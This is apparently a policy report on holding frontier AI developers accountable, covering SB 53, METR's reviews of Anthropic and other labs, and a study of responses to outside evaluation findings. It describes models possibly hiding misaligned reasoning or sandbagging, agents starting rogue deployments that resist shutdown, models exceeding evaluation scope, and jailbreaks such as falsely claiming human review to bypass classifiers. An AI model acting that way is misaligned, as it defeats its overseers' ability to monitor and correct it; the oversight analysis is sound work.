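Anthropic owed these reasons to nobody in particular. It calls the policy voluntary and had always kept the power to revise it. It explained itself in public on the day of the change, more fully than many companies would have. But neither regulators nor the governments that had received its pledge at Seoul could ask, for example, why it had not kept the pause for the most extreme risks or put the change to outsiders beforehand.

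GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, was cautiously favourable in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It welcomed the risk reports and the roadmap for improving transparency, but noted that both still rely largely on the company's own reporting. It considered honesty about constraints better than commitments a company won't follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July Anthropic had already reached version 3.4, which had the same headings on risk reports and external review.

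### What California's law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53* (2025). The Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenues above $500 million.

| What a large developer must do | Who receives it | What the developer still decides |
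|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | The public | The thresholds and safeguards |
| Publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to the framework | The public | Whether to make the change, and what counts as a good reason |
| Publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model | The public | Which tests to run and how fully to summarise them |
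| Send summaries of the risks from its internal use of models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | The schedule, if it prefers one other than every three months |

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including thresholds, outside assessment and the internal use of models. The Act sets no minimum for any of them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that under the law a company basically has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

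A transparency report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A model card containing this information is enough. Under such a rule, Google could hardly have left Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card for three weeks, because "deploying" a model means making it available to others. The rule exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. Google called the release an experiment, but it would be difficult to argue that hundreds of millions of users were given access mainly for development or evaluation.

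Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The Act also protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. These employees may know whether a test took place, which a group like the Midas Project can only infer. A separate clause requires developers to report critical safety incidents.

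The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. OpenAI could rely on this exemption for its assurance that it had complied with SB 53, even if a court rejected its reading of the table. But the exemption covers only statements. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation, and the Act's text provides no good-faith defence for it.

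Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Gallagher compares that sum with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. A watchdog group can publicise a suspected breach in the hope that the Attorney General will sue, but the Act gives it no right to bring a case itself or to learn why the state decided against one. The Attorney General's role also narrowed as the bill developed. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed the power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers. A state department makes annual recommendations instead.

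Under the Act, the public gets more information than under the voluntary arrangement, and the company faces a legal penalty. The process for questioning the company has changed much less. The Act sets no regular occasion for an official to ask why a threshold is where it is and for the developer to have to answer. An Attorney General who suspects a violation has to rely on investigative powers from outside the Act.

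It also matters which document the law makes binding. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The commitment to pause that Anthropic later dropped was therefore in a policy it did not treat as its legal framework, so the duty to justify material changes did not obviously apply. OpenAI similarly designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document California requires, while its Preparedness Framework describes practices that may go further. Under this division, breaking the Preparedness Framework does not by itself violate SB 53. OpenAI did not use this argument in its reply to Nolan, however, and instead defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework.

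The law could still apply to the voluntary policies. The Act defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General could perhaps argue that the detailed voluntary policy counts too. A company that falsely claimed to follow its voluntary policy could also be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

### How much "trust but verify" verifies

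SB 53 draws on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state's governor, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement the law, explains the reasoning. Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then verify what the companies claim.

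This is a reasonable defence of letting developers write the first draft. A legislature that had fixed detailed cybersecurity thresholds in 2024 would probably have had to replace them by now. But the defence depends on verification, and the statute provides much more for disclosure than for verification. Officials receive the company's own summaries, and the Act makes no provision for checking them against the underlying tests.

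Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step and identify several gaps. They want California to build up the organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies, to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They leave open how detailed a framework must be, which will largely determine whether thin compliance documents are good enough. This work comes from a small field. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.

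### Whether penalties make companies promise less

If the state fines developers for departing from their safety frameworks, their lawyers will presumably advise them to write vaguer ones, which are harder to break. The public could then end up with weaker promises than it had when compliance was voluntary.

The compliance documents are the best evidence for this worry. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes the second of three levels of hacking ability in nearly the same words as the High threshold. But the table of levels lists no required safeguards, and OpenAI instead promises to apply "appropriate" measures suited to the model. A complaint like the Midas Project's would be hard to bring under that wording. Gallagher makes the same criticism of Anthropic's compliance document, which defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

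Anthropic's decision to drop the pause is weaker evidence. The company had already put its legal obligations in another document, and Karnofsky and Kaplan talked about competitors, not fines. Companies also weaken voluntary promises. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024, before legislators introduced SB 53, that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

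One response is to set a minimum standard, so that companies cannot avoid obligations by promising less. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI preferred the bill that New York's legislature had passed, which required reasonable safety protocols and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. ARI also wanted federal agencies to be able to set formal standards. Gallagher points to financial auditing, where an expert nonprofit under a federal regulator, rather than each company, writes the accounting rules. But Ball has argued that the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards, and he counts SB 53's flexibility as a strength. He may be right about detailed technical rules, but a duty to take reasonable precautions would not require officials to write them.

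Another reply is to penalise a developer more for failing to explain a departure than for the departure itself. This is close to Lindberg's narrow account of accountability, in which an actor faces sanctions only for not justifying its decisions. A developer could then make a specific promise at less risk, knowing that if circumstances changed, it would owe a regulator an explanation and answers to follow-up questions. But a developer with a poor explanation could still go ahead, so the gravest risks would also need firm limits.

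SB 53's rule on changes makes companies only partly answerable. Suppose the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under the Act in February, and the company had added its condition about autonomy on 4 February, the day before it published the system card. OpenAI could have released the model on schedule and published its justification as late as 6 March. The Attorney General could have sued if OpenAI had not published a justification, but the Act would not have required the company to answer any questions about it.

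## METR's invited reviews of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI

Developers have invited METR to question them about their safety decisions several times since August 2025. SB 53 gives no official a regular opportunity to do this. METR has read the developers' unpublished documents, sent back questions and published its disagreements with some of the answers.

METR's first work with these companies was far more closed. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023. METR later asked people not to call this an audit, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. A confidentiality agreement covered all of this work, and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to influence a release.

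METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment from the companies for its assessments, only access and free use of their models. Donations provide most of its funding, and it refuses any made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Losing a company's invitation would therefore not ruin METR, but it could not do these reviews without one.

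### How METR questioned Anthropic in 2025

The first review concerned a risk report that Anthropic wrote before it had to. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the exercise as practice for duties that the company's own policy might later impose. It argued that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

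An appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the exchange. On 20 August Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, marked with its planned redactions and their replacement text. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. Anthropic also shared a draft of its internal review, samples of data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of its thresholds. It let METR ask Apollo Research, another evaluator, what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of the model.

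METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist. Outside tests depend on assumptions about how a company built its model, and outsiders can't check most of these by running the model. For example, a low score would mean little if earlier versions had deliberately done badly on tests, and perhaps only the company would know that they had. The checklist contained ten such assumptions, and METR asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one and why. The broadest was that Anthropic was not withholding anything else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5.

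A company could give false answers, so METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist and look for errors. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could privately contact them and other staff. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist, but a single interview is weak evidence that all ten answers were accurate.

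After reading the full draft and the checklist, METR asked for more detail on five points.

| METR's question | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| How does Anthropic know that its monitoring is accurate? | It shared evidence. |
| What happened with a "deceptive AI" persona seen in early versions of the model? | It shared evidence. |
| How did it estimate the growth in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) between models? | It shared a little about its method, and more later. METR could not verify the estimates. |
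| How much could training have distorted the model's written reasoning? | It investigated again and corrected its first answer. |
| Had any employee blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it? | It had received no reports of breaches of its policy related to sabotage. |

### What the questions changed

The question about written reasoning had the clearest effect. Claude Opus 4 can write out its reasoning as it works, and Anthropic treated the lack of suspicious reasoning as evidence that the model had no hidden aims. That evidence is weaker if training has penalised the model for what it writes, because the model may have learned to leave things out. Anthropic answered in the checklist that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and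 later published information on the problem in another model's system card. METR used the corrected answer to support one of its main objections, that the model could reason about misaligned goals without writing this down.

The mistake in the first answer may well have been honest, but a questionnaire without follow-up questions would not have corrected it, and it would have appeared in the public report.

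METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. It found no critical ones, meaning none that made it doubt Anthropic's overall conclusion. An earlier version of the review had 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version had 3 significant and 9 minor. METR notes in a footnote that some of the final issues were new, so probably more than half of the original 23 had been removed. METR credits Anthropic with addressing many of them, but readers can't check this because METR did not publish the earlier version.

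METR also assessed the redactions, which ordinary readers could not judge for themselves. It considered whether Anthropic's reasons were good, whether the company had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the redacted passages mattered to any disagreement. It found the redactions small and reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers more about the redacted evidence on how its models differed.

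A confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. METR says it did not soften its conclusions or tone. It had understood informally that Anthropic would look only for leaked secrets and would not judge the conclusions. However, because this understanding was informal, Anthropic could have abandoned it.

### Keeping a record of the first draft

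METR kept a better record of its next review, the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared its risk report on 11 February 2026, and METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, some of which took several rounds. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, received a revised risk report on 3 March, and then published a review of each version. In the second review, METR raised two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones, and an appendix listed everything it had removed.

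METR recommends the review of the February version, because it covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. If METR published only its final verdict, a company could submit a weak draft, let METR find the mistakes, and be judged on the corrected version.

One of METR's remaining objections concerned a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of 16 employees thought better tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that, according to the system card, three of them had originally called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR could not tell how much the follow-up had pressured them, and thought Anthropic's summary somewhat overstated the result.

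METR labelled several other objections "resolved by private correspondence". It had asked, for instance, why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research, and it dropped the objection after Anthropic privately explained the cause. The public cannot see these explanations, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have put them in its report. On these points, Anthropic was answerable to METR, and the public had to rely on METR's judgement.

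Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review. The main safeguard was that METR could say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. In the end, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR said that in future it wanted companies to have only a right to redact.

The timing further limited what the review could achieve. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Some of its confidence therefore came from evidence that a developer would not have when deciding whether to release a model.

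METR's next review, in May 2026, was more critical. It assessed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey to argue that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so.

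This time METR already knew a good deal about the company. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also drew on answers and redacted passages from its March work. A returning reviewer can compare new answers with old ones more easily than one invited only once.

METR thus found that Anthropic had reached a correct conclusion without adequate evidence. In many fields, an organisation whose safety case fails must produce a better one before it can continue. Here the direct result was a revised document. METR expected Anthropic to change the public report and published a second review to match, but it had no power to impose conditions on the model's use.

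### Four companies that could leave silently

In its reviews of Anthropic, METR responded to an argument the company had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR chose the question itself and put it to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going despite attempts to stop it.

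Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which confidential facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March 2026 but could not have made them highly robust.

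METR assessed the companies over a set period, whether or not they were about to release anything. This closes a gap left by model cards, which a developer normally publishes only at release, when its own staff may already have used the model for months. METR intended to repeat the exercise.

The companies could not veto the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after hearing their comments. Even so, METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and explained why.

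One reason was that, until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw for any reason and METR would not tell the public. If a fifth company had joined, received an alarming private report and left, the published report would still have covered four companies, and readers could not have known about the fifth. Companies with the worst results would also have the strongest reason to leave, so the ones that stayed might look safer than the industry as a whole. The right to withdraw without public notice worked much like a veto over a company's own part of the report, except that the company had to use it before seeing the public text.

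The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. It removed some interesting supporting details without saying so. Anthropic had followed a stricter rule in 2025, marking every redaction in its report where it occurred.

METR acknowledged that the need to stay on good terms with the companies also influenced it. It pushed back on relatively few redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A careful researcher might leave out a weak claim anyway. Avoiding comparisons is more harmful, because customers, investors and legislators can hardly press the worst performer to improve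 if they don't know which company it is.

METR stood by its findings despite all this and called the pilot an excellent step forward. It said future assessments needed clearer standards for what companies must disclose, both to the assessor and to the public.

### More access and more redaction

METR lists a second exercise, dated August to October 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and give the public their evidence and conclusions. They would need expertise and independence, and should hold no shares in the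 company. Anthropic still chose the evaluators, and it named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as two others.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published one more review under the old terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight and expected different terms in future.

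The larger assessment appeared on 5 November. Its dates match the second exercise on METR's list, but it covers only Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR had interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI helping to build AI. It estimated that the models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its best guess was that AI was the main reason. Its team had some disagreements, and it warned that progress on messier tasks might not have sped up as much.

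METR had also seen both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Chan and Huamani reported that METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which no outsider could have discovered from that version alone.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. Anthropic's staff have to make such judgements under the pressure Karnofsky described, while METR, which had no product to delay, found the evidence less reassuring.

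However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though it let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk with the public, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see roughly what was missing, which the four-company pilot had not guaranteed.

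| Review | What METR worked from | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Full report, checklist, follow-up questions, one interview | Review it before publication |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Full report, answers on more than two dozen points | Redact or veto |
| Four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models and confidential information | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave before approving its use |
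| Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Internal risk report | Redact or veto |
| Anthropic's acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data provided over about 11 weeks, staff interviews | Redact confidential information |

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If its methods have doubled its pace, publishing them could speed up its rivals. But outsiders need the same evidence to judge how worried to be. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently had they seen it.

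### Whether goodwill is enough

A comment below the online summary of the four-company pilot raised the main objection, that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation. Refusing the companies' money does not solve this, because METR still depends on them for access. It can test public models without a developer's help, as it did with those of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, but only a company can show it internal incidents or unreleased models.

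METR's record with Anthropic is the best answer to this objection. In May 2026 METR wrote that the company's evidence did not support its conclusion. Anthropic responded over the following months by giving METR more access, and in November METR published two findings that were very likely unwelcome to the company. Nothing in this sequence suggests that Anthropic punished METR for criticism or that METR held back to avoid punishment.

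But this record covers only one, unusually willing company. Chan and Huamani note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had championed embedded evaluators in September and named METR as a suitable one. OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI had already let METR investigate a serious incident. Google and Meta took part in the pilot, in which METR avoided comparing companies. A company with more to hide could decline the next invitation, or accept it and leave silently.

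A second objection is that these reviews put the burden of proof on the public. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in a personal capacity, describes companies' safety claims as too imprecise to verify or disprove. A vague claim can survive a review because nobody can refute it. METR's own caution sometimes adds to the problem. In May it accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field, and in the pilot it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend. Each decision was reasonable, but together they mean that doubts tend to favour the company, which can carry on without having shown that its models are safe.

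Under the existing arrangement, when the evidence was inadequate, METR found better evidence itself. If the developer had the burden of proof, a finding like the one in May would oblige it to supply better evidence by a set date or limit its use of the model. METR could fairly reply that in May it also relied on its own tests and referred readers to its original review, where the criticism is plain, but that does not change who has to act when the evidence is inadequate.

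Cotra proposes that outside investigators spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more producing their own evidence, and that they publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that METR was not lying, but they could form their own view on hard scientific questions. They could also judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less by hiring a friendly one. METR's current proposal to developers goes some way in this direction. METR, rather than the companies, chose the topics it wants to examine: the companies' internal incidents, whether their agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up their research.

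Cotra accepts that trade secrets make complete openness impossible. Still, the November assessment, published six weeks later, fell well short of this ideal because Anthropic had removed so much. Readers could see METR's conclusions and a list of what was missing, but they had to trust METR's judgement on the most important evidence.

The developers' case for secrecy also has some force, because everyone who holds a secret is another possible target for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public AI models and later probed its systems for weaknesses, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a good reason to limit who sees the evidence, but not to let the developer alone decide what the public may read, since the developer also has commercial reasons for secrecy.

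A public authority bound to secrecy could make that decision instead. It could read the full assessment, overrule redactions that protected only the company's reputation, and act on the rest. METR and the authority would divide the work as Bovens's audit office and parliament do, and METR would need the right to share with the authority what METR cannot publish. The authority could also insist that the company reply publicly, which METR cannot do. Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about the November findings.

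## How often developers publicly respond to outside findings

The public record of METR's exchanges with Anthropic lets readers follow some criticisms from METR's question to the company's correction. Outside evaluators have published hundreds of other reports on frontier models. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, Belfer Center, 18 November 2026) counted how often companies visibly acted on the findings of such reports. It found no public response that met its definition for 86% of the findings that pointed to a significant risk.

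The Belfer Center is a research centre at Harvard. Casper, an assistant professor at Harvard Kennedy School, knows this work from the evaluators' side because he earlier did a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute.

### How the researchers sorted the findings

They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. From these they extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, about two and a half per report.

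Most of these findings contained nothing specific for a company to respond to. The researchers kept only findings that were empirical and adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard according to developers' own published safety frameworks. This left 211 findings, which they call "trackable." Of these, 179 met the criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

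Using the developers' own frameworks as the standard makes the results harder for companies to dismiss, because the frameworks cover hazards the companies have said they worry about. It probably also narrows the study. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) mentions bad mental health advice and non-consensual intimate imagery among the harms that AI already causes, and OpenAI's framework, for example, tracks neither. Developers might respond to findings about those harms at a different rate.

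The requirement that the developer be identifiable also matters, because nobody can answer for an anonymous model. In an August 2026 post on outside cybersecurity tests, OpenAI said the UK institute had told it on 3 August that models from OpenAI "and another lab" had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a routine evaluation. The post does not name the other lab, so readers don't know which company besides OpenAI to ask about this.

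A response counted only if the developer publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The response also had to be proportionate, so a token change after a serious finding would presumably not count.

### What the numbers show

| Findings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | |
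| Trackable adverse findings | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Those meeting the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% of the 211 |
| With a specific and proportionate public response | 25 | 14% of the 179 |
| Without one | 154 | 86% of the 179 |
| With documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of the 211 |
| With binding action | 1 | 0.5% of the 211 |

The 14% and the 19% have different denominators, so they do not show that policymakers were more responsive than companies. The researchers could document some policy uptake for about one in five trackable findings, but in 39 of those 40 cases it was not binding on anyone, so the developer was free to carry on as before.

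Lack of time explains some of this. A finding from August 2026 had less than four months to draw a documented response before the study came out, and legislation usually takes far longer. A law may also rest on dozens of findings without citing any of them. But a company can patch a flaw and say so within days, so lack of time is a weaker explanation for the 154, at least for the older ones.

### Answered and half-answered findings

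Two announcements from 12 September 2025 show what a public response looks like, though the findings they discuss may not be among the 179. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, found the flaws. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

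CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack on the AI agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI wrote that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. It credited CAISI and described the danger plainly, but did not say what the fix was.

OpenAI's account of its work with the UK institute is harder to follow. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI wrote that some led to product fixes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to further training of its classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden content. It gave a couple of examples, but readers can't match each report to an outcome or tell whether every report led to one.

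Yet the safeguards probably did improve. According to OpenAI, the institute judged that they had become substantially stronger and that, by the end, defeating the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. Staff from both sides met about once a week, so the institute could press OpenAI about each weakness. The public got a summary afterwards.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) contains both a clear response to outside findings and a nearly absent one. Government testers found they could get past Anthropic's classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched this. The testers also encoded harmful exchanges to build a universal jailbreak, a method of getting a model to comply with many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic restructured its safeguards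 to deal with the whole class of attack.

The last item on Anthropic's list is an automated system that the testers built to improve attacks step by step. They had recently used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, "which we are using to improve our safeguards". The public can't tell from this whether the attack still works. The discovery was recent, so Anthropic may not have finished improving the safeguards. Without a later update, though, no specific mitigation would be publicly linked to the finding.

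Both companies chose which findings to announce, so these are likely to be among the better cases.

### Fixing a problem and answering for it

Several different kinds of conduct would leave a finding without a qualifying response, so the total of 154 such findings is not a count of dangers that developers ignored.

| What the developer does | Meets the study's definition? | Does the risk fall? | Does the public get an answer? |
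|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the problem and credits the finding | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Fixes it and publishes nothing | No | Probably | No |
| Announces an improvement without mentioning the finding | No | Probably | In part |
| Explains publicly why it will change nothing | No | No | Yes |
| Credits the finding and adds a safeguard that fails | Yes | No | Yes, but a misleading one |
| Does nothing and says nothing | No | No | No |

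Researchers at the security firm Radware found that a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature left users' email data vulnerable. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable* relayed a Bloomberg report, citing the researchers, that OpenAI had fixed the flaw. If OpenAI published nothing itself, the definition would count this fix as no response, even though it made users safer.

We therefore can't tell from the study how much risk remains. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57%, and the headline figure would still be 86%. The Belfer Center researchers therefore conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

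The 25 documented responses call for similar caution, because a company can announce a mitigation that nobody else has checked. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK institute was unable to "verify the effectiveness of the final configuration" of the model's safeguards. The article concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and notes that companies have no obligation to listen to evaluators.

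However, it is right to leave out private fixes when measuring answerability to the public. If a developer fixes a flaw without announcing it, outsiders don't know that the flaw existed or whether the fix will last. Other developers also don't know to check their own models, even though a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's.

Unless a developer names the outside finding that prompted a change, it could present almost any later improvement as its response to almost any criticism. Security is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, and sometimes to delay an announcement until a fix is ready, but it is a poor reason to stay silent permanently. OpenAI and Anthropic both credited government testers and described the weaknesses in general terms, without publishing instructions for attackers.

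The definition fits answerability less well when a developer disagrees with a finding, for example because it thinks the test was badly designed or that existing safeguards already cover the danger. A developer that published such a defence would have answered, but the finding would apparently still count among the 154 because the developer announced no mitigation. Counting reasoned refusals separately would show how many of the 154 are disagreements.

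By early December no developer seemed to have replied publicly to the study. The closest thing to a developer's position is OpenAI's earlier *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), which describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards, and recommends ways to make them more valid. It notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. This is a fair warning that some adverse findings may be wrong, but a developer that thinks a finding is wrong can publish its reasons.

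### Findings that never reached the count

The researchers could count only what evaluators had published. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that evaluators have reasons to hold back. He criticises a set of independence rules from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. In his view, the rules cannot address an evaluator's worry that it won't be invited back after a harsh report, and their check on employment misses pending job offers from the company under evaluation.

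Contracts can also keep a finding from the public. The right to leave METR's four-company pilot, for example, could have had this effect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside companies, recommends guarantees that developers cannot block publication.

Findings suppressed in this way would have had no public response, so including them would raise the 86%. Other omissions have the opposite effect. An evaluator may drop a criticism once the company has dealt with it, as METR did with several of its objections to Anthropic's reports, and a study of published findings then misses that success. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The count also excludes what developers find in their own tests, which are more numerous.

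### How to tell silence from inaction

A developer can't act on a finding it never receives. Longpre and Appel report that many researchers don't tell developers about the flaws they discover, partly because they lack legal protection, and that others tell only one company when several have the same flaw. Findings from evaluators under contract are more likely to reach the developer because these evaluators have a contact there. A university group that posts a paper online may have no contact at any developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls contracted evaluators "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for independent researchers.

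Longpre and Appel propose a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body to pass reports to every affected company. If that body also recorded when each company received a report, it would be clear later whether a company had ignored a finding or never received it.

A company's published documents often reveal little about what it decided to do in response to outside findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards frequently mention outside evaluators but give few details of what they did. Detailed reports that include the developer's reply would be more useful, because readers could compare each promised action with the concern that prompted it.

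Someone could also ask the companies directly. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, grades developers on safety, and the survey for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had six questions on external testing before release. A similar survey could list particular findings and ask what the company had done about each. But companies would be describing their own conduct, and those with the worst records might not reply.

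An auditor or regulator with access to internal records could check developers' answers by examining a random sample of the findings. A sample of 50 of the 154 would be enough to estimate, to within about 12 percentage points, the share that developers had quietly fixed. The results could be public even if the individual records stayed confidential.

Outsiders can repeat the original test on models that are still available. If an attack no longer works, the developer has probably changed something, though not necessarily because of the finding. If it still works a year after the developer received the report, that is good evidence of inaction, whatever the developer has announced since.

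## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the investigation it invited

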